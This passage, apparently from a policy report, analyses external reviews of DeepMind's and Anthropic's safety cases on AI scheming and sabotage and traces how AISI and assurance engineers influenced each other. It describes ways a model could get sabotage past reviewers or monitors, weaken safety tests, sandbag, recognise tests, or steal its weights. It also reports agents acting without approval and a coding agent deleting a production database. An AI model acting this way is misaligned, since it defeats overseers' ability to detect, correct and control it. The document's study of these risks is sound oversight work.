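Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the reviewers would not influence one another. The team then analysed it with Assurance 2.0, the stricter form of CAE. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of people defending their own model.

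Many of the reviewers' findings were already in their notes from the first reading. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more of them. This suggests that a few experts could find the main gaps in a safety case quickly, and that much of the three months went into working out the details. The reviewers write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing documents.

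### Missing definitions and hazard analysis

Most of the early findings concern what the safety case covers:

| Question | DeepMind's answer | The reviewers' difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What decision does the case support? | Not stated | They could think of 14 possible purposes, from supporting a release to heading off regulation. |
| What is severe harm? | Examples, but no threshold | They could not tell how large a harm the claim rules out. |
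| What is the system? | Mainly the model, with people overseeing it | Tools, memory and monitors also affect what the model can do. |
| Where will people use it? | In "internal deployment" | This could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. |
| How long is the case valid? | For immediate successors within four months | No measurable change in the model would end it sooner. |
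| What are the hazards? | Three kinds of sabotage, described in prose | They found no hazard log, severity ratings or argument that the list is complete. |

In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Nobody can check a claim about harm of an unspecified size, so the reviewers set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based it on a New York law and British government guidance.

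The unclear system boundary affects the argument because a model that cannot work out for itself where it is running may still learn this from its instructions, stored notes or tools. The reviewers drew up their own description of a deployed system, with 11 components, including the people who approve its actions. DeepMind's tests mostly examine one of these, the central language model.

The reviewers also did some of the missing hazard analysis themselves. In some of their scenarios, a model weakens the company's defences and a more capable successor takes advantage. For example, the earlier model might help write the software that tests future models for safety, and make one of the pass marks slightly easier to reach.

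In three other scenarios, a Google employee creates the danger by mistake. One employee gives an agent under test powerful credentials and an open internet connection. Another lets a coding assistant change a live service without proper review. In the third, a hurried engineer releases an AI agent's security fix, which contains a new weakness. The reviewers judged stealth and situational awareness helpful in all three scenarios but necessary in none, so these dangers would remain even if DeepMind's tests were perfectly accurate.

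The main claim of DeepMind's paper is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that this broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This weakens any objection from DeepMind that the paper is about scheming and not about careless employees. The clarification made the claim easier to interpret, but it also left DeepMind with a claim that is harder to defend.

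### The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents

Step 1 depends on a claim about people: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." If this is true, a model under the same oversight would need to be stealthier than almost any employee. DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as its evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of comparison with human staff. They offered two counter-examples:

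- **CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024:** the security company's faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses were $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.
- **Knight Capital, 1 August 2012:** the trading firm installed faulty software, which sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's met it. Because employees under ordinary oversight did cause severe harm in the CrowdStrike case, DeepMind's claim about people is false if taken literally.

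However, DeepMind presumably meant people who intend to do harm, and both cases were accidents. Unlike someone who makes a mistake, a saboteur has to know which change will do damage and get it past colleagues without raising suspicion.

The accidents still matter, because a saboteur can make a harmful change look like an honest mistake. Suppose human reviewers catch 99 out of every 100 such changes. A model that tries 100 times has a chance of

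1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of getting at least one through. On average it would also be caught 99 times, so its success depends on whether staff treat those failures as ordinary bugs or as signs of sabotage. Passing sabotage off as carelessness is a form of stealth, but it may not require the skill of the best humans. DeepMind had itself noted that AI agents may have more opportunities to do harm than people have, and may therefore need less stealth.

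The two accidents are a good reason to doubt the "top human-level" threshold, but they do not show that a model with no stealth could carry out deliberate sabotage. The reviewers write only that the cases weaken DeepMind's inference.

A better counter-example, Société Générale, appears only in an appendix to the review. In 2008 the French bank lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden from its controls. This was deliberate concealment under oversight, and the loss was well above $1 billion. Kerviel was not trying to ruin the bank, and DeepMind could reply that he was unusually good at hiding things. But he was a junior trader, which makes it harder to argue that only the most skilled humans can evade a company's controls for long enough to do severe harm.

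### Defeaters and the strength of the evidence

The reviewers list 20 defeaters in the argument, 10 of which DeepMind had already pointed out. For example, DeepMind had warned that the tests might be too specific and that it had compared the model with very few people. Under Assurance 2.0, DeepMind should have either resolved each defeater or estimated the remaining risk and explained why it was acceptable. Instead, DeepMind wrote that it expected the safety case to hold in the near future.

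DeepMind also attached test results directly to claims without explaining why the results supported them. York had criticised claim C2.2 in the cyber template for the same reason.

The reviewers also object to the backup in step 2, which lets DeepMind show that the model lacks either stealth or awareness. They want it to show that the model lacks both, because guidance on CAE discourages arguments in which either of two subclaims is enough. DeepMind's logic is sound if step 1 is true. But if a model's instructions can make up for its lack of awareness, only its lack of stealth still prevents harm, so a test of awareness gives little protection.

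To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely a model is to fail if it really lacks the ability:

P(fails the tests | lacks the ability) / P(fails the tests | has the ability)

Suppose 95% of models without the ability would fail the tests, and only 5% of models with it would. The ratio is 19, and someone who was 50% confident that the model lacks the ability should become 95% confident after it fails. If the tests are so narrow that half the models with the ability would fail, the ratio is only 1.9 and confidence rises to about 66%.

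These figures are invented. The reviewers thought that any real ones would be too subjective, and graded the evidence in words:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does poorly on the tests. | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The tests capture the ability that matters. | Moderate support | Weak support |
| The model lacks the ability in real use. | Weak support | Weak support |

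Only two of the five stealth tests provided much support. A poor result on one of the other three might mean only that the model was bad at planning. Nine of the eleven awareness tests measure essentially the same thing: whether a model notices that its own settings are holding it back and changes them. The reviewers count about three distinct awareness tests as a result. Most of the tests also take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds from stored notes over several weeks.

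The two reviewers who did the grading found that it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles. They did not find the grades themselves directly useful, and recommended the exercise only to teams with time to spare.

### Can behavioural tests justify a release?

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, or structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. In these, they did not argue that Gemini would cause severe harm.

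The first is about testing in general. The reviewers think that behavioural tests of a model whose workings nobody understands cannot, on their own, justify a release when a failure could cause severe harm. They repeat Bloomfield and Rushby's point that testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that such systems need. The tests also cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that understands its situation and chooses not to act on it. DeepMind acknowledged the second possibility, a form of sandbagging, but did not rule it out.

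The second counter-case concerns DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. AI agents can produce more work than people can check, and reviewers get tired or start to trust the agents too much. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models influenced people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

In the third, the reviewers argue that testing the product is not enough without assurance about the company. Good scores do not show that DeepMind will repeat the tests after each update, protect the testing software from the model, maintain oversight under commercial pressure, or give the work to competent people. AISI had made a similar point about safety culture in November 2024.

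Using tests to support an inability argument is defensible, because a developer doesn't need to measure a tiny failure rate to support the claim that a model can't do something. Sandbagging also requires some situational awareness, and if that awareness develops gradually, tests may detect it before a model has enough to hide it.

This defence works best when a model is far below the danger level and the tests cover the relevant ability well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already solved two of the five stealth challenges, and the reviewers doubted the coverage of the awareness tests. Later experiments add to the concern about hidden abilities. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models sometimes recognise a simulated scenario as a test, and typically behave more safely when they do. Those experiments measured how models tend to behave rather than what they can do, so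 they bear only indirectly on DeepMind's argument.

DeepMind still relies on tests when a model's capabilities seem low enough. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the capability levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". DeepMind requires a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level. A test that underestimates a model's capabilities could weaken a safety case, and under this rule it could also lead DeepMind not to write one.

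### DeepMind's side

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. If the paper was research, its lack of a hazard log or a confidence estimate is not a serious failing. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described the relevant capability levels as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". At least one outside reader may not have considered the paper a safety case for a real product. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* described Anthropic's October 2025 report as the first time a developer had produced "something like a safety case for a model".

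DeepMind cited the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and later used the same argument to assess Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains why the company judged the newer model acceptable for deployment. Outside testers had found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges.

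This report is some of the best evidence for applying a strict standard, but the reviewers do not cite it. DeepMind still had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment and called its approach exploratory, yet it was using the argument to explain why a worrying result should be given little weight.

DeepMind also made the criticism possible by publishing the argument and the tests and acknowledging many of the weaknesses. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for frontier models, and say its gaps reflect the state of the field. They worry that their criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases. Disclosure can vary between models. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* complains that DeepMind gave only a brief summary of its safety tests for a later model.

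DeepMind does not seem to have replied publicly to the review. On 17 April 2026, six days before the date on an early copy of the review, it replaced the exploratory levels in its framework with a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind promises to periodically assess the remaining risk from any model that reaches this level, considering the model's tendencies, the company's defences and high-risk internal uses.

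These changes address some of the reviewers' concerns, including one from the first reading that the safety case covered what the model could do but not what it was inclined to do. DeepMind may have seen a draft by then, but it may just as well have been planning the changes for months. Reaching the new level does not trigger a safety case requirement.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an independent evaluator, had much closer access when it reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage by the company's own models. Anthropic published the first report as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety framework.

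For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and a critique by its own staff, and answered a checklist of assumptions METR expected to rely on. METR then interviewed one employee who had not seen the answers, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One question was about the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that training had applied negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. An outsider with only the published documents would have been very unlikely to discover this.

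For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The table compares both reviews with the one of DeepMind:

| | DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Published documents and a clarification of the main claim | Unredacted drafts, checklist answers, one interview | Unredacted report and answers to questions |
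| Duration | Three months, part-time | About ten weeks | About three weeks |
| Developer's control over publication | Could comment on a draft | Checked for confidential information and changed nothing | Could veto publication; METR reworded one minor point |
| Main verdict | The argument does not justify its conclusion. | The risk is low. | The risk is very low but not negligible. |
| Changes during the review | None documented | METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12. | METR dropped two significant and six minor issues after revisions. |

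METR judged whether the risk was low, whereas Barrett's team judged whether DeepMind had shown that it was. Both verdicts could be right, even about the same model, because the risk could be low even if DeepMind's argument for that was weak.

METR also found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6. Anthropic's main upper bound on the model's abilities came from a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five of them had first given a more positive answer and changed it, possibly under some pressure, after Anthropic followed up with them. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model would find it very hard to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might recognise the tests.

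METR agreed with the overall conclusion partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is useful evidence of a different kind from test results, but developers don't have it when deciding whether to release a model for the first time. Safe public use also reveals less about how safe a model is when it has special access inside the company.

The comparison suggests that DeepMind could have resolved some of the findings about its safety case by explaining what the paper was for, who would use the model, and whether a hazard log existed. Better access would not by itself have fixed the narrow tests or the weak support for step 1.

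METR gave up some independence in return for access, since Anthropic had a general right to veto the second review. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive information. Google took part in a pilot study of misalignment risk inside four AI companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### What institutes could use

No AI safety institute took part when Barrett's team applied its review method to DeepMind's safety case, although the team hoped that institutes would use its recommendations. AISI did have access to DeepMind's models. DeepMind said in August 2025 that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). That December, Google DeepMind (2025) described a partnership with the institute.

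The reviewers' recommendations would help an institute decide what to request from a developer:

- the decision that the safety case supports, and the exact version of the model
- a description of the whole system, including its tools, memory and human overseers
- a hazard log, limits on acceptable risk, and an assessment of the risk that remains
- the design of each test, including any measures against sandbagging
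- the parts of the argument that the developer considers weakest
- the changes that would make the safety case invalid

Reviewers should make their own list of hazards before they read the developer's, because gaps are hard to notice in a list they have already accepted. Barrett's team suggests that developers show confidential evidence to trusted reviewers and tell the public that it exists. A government institute could be one of these reviewers, particularly if it already handles secret information about cyber-attacks or weapons.

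Time is a bigger problem, because DeepMind expected its safety case to cover models released within four months, and a three-month review would use up most of that period. Six people working full-time could do the same four person-months of work in about three weeks, which is close to the time METR spent on Opus 4.6. But that work covered only one round of criticism. The developer would also need time to reply, and the institute might have to review several companies' models at once.

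An institute without regulatory powers would also depend on developers to cooperate. Even a body with formal authority may not use it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review of its risk reports but had not done so for the August 2026 report.

It is unclear whether any institute has adopted the recommendations, but they have at least reached machine-learning researchers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* was on the 2026 programme of ICML, one of the field's main conferences.

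## What each community changed afterwards

Assurance researchers and AI safety institutes were reacting to the same fast-improving models, so they could have reached similar conclusions independently. A change is good evidence that one community influenced the other only if it followed contact between them, the people who made it credit the other community, and nothing else explains it equally well.

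### AISI's safety case work after February 2025

In mid-November 2026, the newest post under "Safety Cases" on AISI's *Blog* was from 10 February 2025. AISI still published on safety cases after that date, but no longer treated them as a separate line of work. In March 2025, it was recruiting for teams on safeguards against misuse, AI control and alignment, and in May 2025 it filed its post on the misuse safeguards example under "Red Team".

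According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda* of May 2025, staff across its teams work on safety cases and use them to decide which experiments matter most. The Control team drafts safety case sketches to find gaps in existing ways of containing a model. The Autonomous Systems team uses them to work out which future capabilities would defeat today's controls, and then builds tests for those capabilities.

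The Alignment team turned a gap in a sketch into a research project. A model might behave honestly during training and still become malicious when it meets an unusual input, so AISI defined the search for such inputs as a separate problem. Interpretability researchers can work on this problem without decoding the whole network, while other researchers improve human oversight on the assumption that somebody will solve it. AISI expected to turn many gaps into well-defined problems for existing academic fields.

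AISI came to use safety cases mainly to plan research, and much less as documents for developers to submit. Irving had proposed using safety case sketches this way in August 2024, so AISI did not need assurance researchers to suggest it.

Safety engineering's influence shows most clearly in the methods of the Autonomous Systems team, which adapts STPA and fault tree analysis to map the ways people could lose control of AI. AISI credits "other safety-critical industries, such as nuclear and aviation". In fault tree analysis, an engineer starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. To steal its own weights, for example, a model might have to reach the files, copy them to an outside server and avoid the monitors. A safeguard that reliably prevents any one of these steps would block that route.

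AISI published the agenda six months after the Berkeley conference, where Bloomfield and Rushby had complained about missing hazard analysis. The conference plausibly influenced the agenda, but the evidence doesn't establish that it did. Goemans and colleagues had already suggested STPA in the cyber template before the conference, both methods are standard, and AISI names the industries rather than any researcher.

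### Risk models and tests

In early 2026, AISI set up a team to study how AI agents could cause harm and what the British government could do about it. The job advertisement, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, gives the hiring manager as Benjamin Hilton, lead author of the institute's statement of method on safety cases, and the team's adviser as Irving. AISI lists three of its safety case papers as related work.

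A researcher on this team might write out the steps by which a deceptive model inside an AI company could do serious harm, and the assumptions behind each step. AISI's red teams would then run the tests that reveal most about whether harm could happen this way. The researcher would then ask which routes to harm would remain once the company adds monitoring or other protections.

This is close to the hazard analysis that safety engineers had been asking for. However, AISI compares its risk models with those for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, and promises to use the national security community's knowledge, but does not mention reactors or aircraft. York's preprint and the review of DeepMind's safety case are also unlikely influences, because applications closed on 8 March 2026, the preprint appeared that same month, and the review came out in April. AISI could have decided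 to study AI agents simply because they were becoming more capable.

Risk models could still bring AISI closer to engineering practice, in which a safety case starts from an analysis of what could go wrong. But they do not replace the safety case, because a team can describe many ways a disaster could happen and test the most likely ones without anyone having to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

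Most of AISI's recent publications report tests. In September 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. A case study from 23 November 2026 shows that the choice of attack policy in a test can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. This is a defeater for a safety case that depends on such a monitor, although AISI's summary does not use the word.

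Reviews of whole safety cases do not seem to have become AISI's main work. Its blog lists evaluations of particular models and monitors, but no review of a developer's whole safety case. The institute may do such reviews privately. Its cyber and autonomy team was still inviting applications in late November 2026, and AISI's *Expression of Interest* describes building evaluations and testing models before release, but does not mention safety cases.

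AISI also had an accident in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI afterwards changed the security of its test environment and investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. In October it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. The accident gave AISI reason to care about containment regardless of what safety engineers had written.

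### Developers' frameworks and risk reports

Developers have not settled on safety cases either. Google DeepMind still uses them only for models that reach a critical capability level. In April 2026 it added an assessment of defences and internal uses. This partly provides the description of the whole system that the external reviewers wanted, but DeepMind does not seem to have linked the change to their review.

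Anthropic's risk reports are closer to Greenblatt's proposal than to anything York or Adelard recommended, and Greenblatt's objections to safety cases came from within AI safety. METR's two reviews of Anthropic show that a developer can accept close outside scrutiny without writing a conventional safety case.

### Two versions of the dependability report

On the assurance side, one report allows a direct comparison between versions from before and after the Berkeley conference in November 2024. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out their general approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* in July 2024 and revised the report in June 2025.

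The central argument was still that, because nobody fully understands a trained model, engineers should trust it as little as possible and put guards around it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to justify confidence in the model itself, for example through careful training.

The introduction and abstract changed considerably:

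| Subject | July 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A history of safety that begins with a Babylonian law on collapsing houses | Widespread harms from near-term AI that fall short of "existential" threats |
| AI safety institutes | Absent | AISI appears as an agency that helps the people responsible for risks |
| Main strategies | Understand the system, and put guards around the parts nobody understands | Avoid faults, tolerate them, and recover from failures |
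| Causes of accidents | Mainly hazards and faults in the system's design | Also working parts that interact badly, as in the CrowdStrike outage |
| Research agenda | Promised in general terms | Hazard analysis, layers of guards, AI perception, and human and machine cognition |

Some of the new material credits the other community. Bloomfield and Rushby name AISI and cite the interim international report from the Seoul summit, on which McDermid was a Senior Adviser. They cite it for the "Swiss cheese model", in which several imperfect layers of protection stop most accidents because their holes rarely line up. This is weak evidence of new learning, since the model came from research on industrial accidents.

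The conference probably had a larger effect. When Bloomfield and Rushby discuss system boundaries and recovery from failure, they cite a recent paper of their own, most likely the one they wrote for Berkeley. That paper also introduced "AFGI", their term for fairly general or fairly good AI, which has its own section in the 2025 report. AISI and GovAI invited papers, which gave the two engineers a reason to develop these ideas. The CrowdStrike outage may also have been a cause, because it happened in the month they released the first version.

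A new footnote covers how the two fields use "safety" and "trustworthy" differently. In dependability research, safety is one part of dependability, and "trustworthy" means much the same as "dependable". AI researchers tend to use "safety" for the general goal and "trustworthiness" for the means of reaching it. A safety engineer and an AI researcher could therefore agree that a model should be "trustworthy" when the engineer means that it should be dependable and the researcher is referring to how it is trained.

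More contact did not make Bloomfield and Rushby more sympathetic to alignment research. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (October 2025), they urged AI safety institutes, governments and funders to examine the deployed system rather than only the model, and to require or encourage outside monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, especially in high-risk uses. They called aligning opaque models intractable, and the emphasis on speculative existential risks "a distraction amounting to regulatory capture".

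They argue that alignment can't be relied on because a language model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare. Further training removes some, but nobody can show that it has removed them all, so something outside the model has to check its output. This is a good argument for outside checks, and AISI's Control team works on much the same principle. Alignment research is still useful, though, because an outside check has fewer bad outputs to catch if the model rarely misbehaves.

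Bloomfield and Rushby also considered existential threats remote, because they thought current technology was a long way from real intelligence. That confidence is harder to share since 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face and AISI's test agents acted against real targets. These incidents could be classed as harms from AFGI, which Bloomfield and Rushby had called urgent, but they had expected such systems to do harm "acting together with humans", whereas these agents took the harmful steps without anyone's approval.

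### York's BIG argument

The clearest case of assurance researchers changing their own framework to include frontier work is the BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues at York published in March 2025. It has connected modules on the ethics of using a system, the safety of the whole system, AI models with a specific purpose, and general-purpose models. Capability tests, red teaming and independent audits supply evidence for the general-purpose module, so a developer's frontier safety case could fit there. A hospital using a frontier model to summarise patients' notes could rely on that module for evidence about the model's dangerous capabilities, but it would still have to show in the system module that doctors would notice a wrong summary. Habli and colleagues call the developer's part "upstream" safety and the hospital's part "downstream" safety. They cite several frontier sketches as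 early examples of upstream work, which they call "significant and essential", but they object that it neglects more immediate harms. They also quote a call in an AISI report from earlier that year for arguments about "more than just the technical system".

### Stroud's talk to dependability researchers

The review of DeepMind's safety case soon reached a wider engineering audience. On 6 May 2026, about two weeks after the date on an early copy of the review, Robert Stroud of Adelard presented *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) to IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group of dependability researchers, in Kaunas, Lithuania. One slide covered DeepMind's case and another covered the review. Stroud took his definition of AI safety from ChatGPT rather than from an institute or a researcher in the field.

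Stroud also cited a recent accident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups with a single command. The agent could list the safety rules it had broken. Stroud inferred from a security firm's analysis that no safeguard should depend on the agent to confirm an irreversible action. For example, a separate program could block the deletion until a person approved it. He concluded that "AI cannot be made trustworthy by AI alone", which is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's position.

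The DeepMind case does not seem to have made much impression on IFIP WG 10.4. Verissimo's rapporteur notes, *Session 4*, record the discussion of how language models fail but leave out the case and its review. The group's summary of the whole meeting, *The Past Shapes the Future* (2026), calls AI the defining challenge for the field and recommends that assurance cases become "living frameworks" that stay valid as systems change. Safety engineers had proposed dynamic safety cases years earlier, so the group could have reached this idea without frontier researchers. The summary encourages engineers to engage with policymakers but does not mention AI safety institutes.

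### Adelard's research for the nuclear regulator

Adelard, whose notation AISI had adopted, was meanwhile advising the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator. Two new reports on ONR's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page update an earlier study for the regulator. That study found that ONR's safety principles were sound but that the guidance would need new interpretation for AI.

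British nuclear engineers normally justify a computer system by showing that the manufacturer followed good practice and by arranging independent checks of the finished product. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains that AI weakens both methods, because there is little settled good practice to follow and the checks often amount to black-box testing. If a model handles two similar pictures correctly, engineers cannot assume it will do the same for a picture in between.

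Adelard recommends assessing an "AI-modulated system", which it defines to include people, data, training and management as well as the AI. Its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes starting with uses that have little effect on safety. The risk rating depends on how much a failure matters and whether anyone would notice it. A system with a minor effect on safety functions is rated low risk if its failures are obvious, but medium risk if its wrong answers look plausible.

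Neither report draws much on frontier AI safety. The characterisation report has 38 references, and the only one from that field is the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which an appendix summarises briefly. The route map does not cite AISI or any frontier safety case. Much of that literature would be of little use to a plant that wants AI to predict when a pump needs maintenance. Adelard also had its own earlier study to build on, and it judged that the study's four areas of work were still valid, though the industry was only at the start of the first phase.

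Adelard asks how far a model's written chain of thought really explains its decisions, and suggests further research. Frontier research would have been directly relevant to this question. Developers who monitor a model's reasoning face the same problem, and AISI had announced plans in May 2025 to test where such monitoring fails.

### Which changes show influence

In the table, a change is "credited" if the people who made it name the other community or its work, "plausible" if the timing and content fit but other explanations remain, and "unsupported" if there is no good evidence of influence.

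| Change | Date | Credit to the other side | Other explanation | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and its partners write safety cases in CAE | From November 2024 | They cite Bloomfield's publications | None needed | Credited |
| AISI maps loss of control with STPA and fault trees | May 2025 | Industries, but no researchers | Both are standard methods | Plausible |
| AISI spreads safety case work across its teams | 2025 | None | Irving's original plan | Unsupported |
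| AISI sets up a risk modelling team | Early 2026 | None | More capable AI agents | Unsupported |
| DeepMind assesses its defences and internal uses | April 2026 | None known | Its own earlier plans | Plausible |
| Anthropic publishes risk reports | By 2026 | None known | Criticism from within AI safety | Unsupported |
| York adds a module for general-purpose models | March 2025 | AISI's report and frontier sketches | Wider use of language models | Credited |
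| Bloomfield and Rushby discuss AISI and the Seoul report | June 2025 | Both by name | None needed | Credited |
| Bloomfield and Rushby add AFGI and recovery from failure | June 2025 | Only their own recent paper | The CrowdStrike outage | Plausible |
| Feakins and colleagues build a sample safety case from frontier sketches | March 2026 | The sketches | None needed | Credited |
| Stroud presents DeepMind's case and its review | May 2026 | Both by name | None needed | Credited |
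| Adelard advises ONR to assess the whole AI-modulated system | March 2026 | One report, in an appendix | Long-standing engineering practice | Unsupported |
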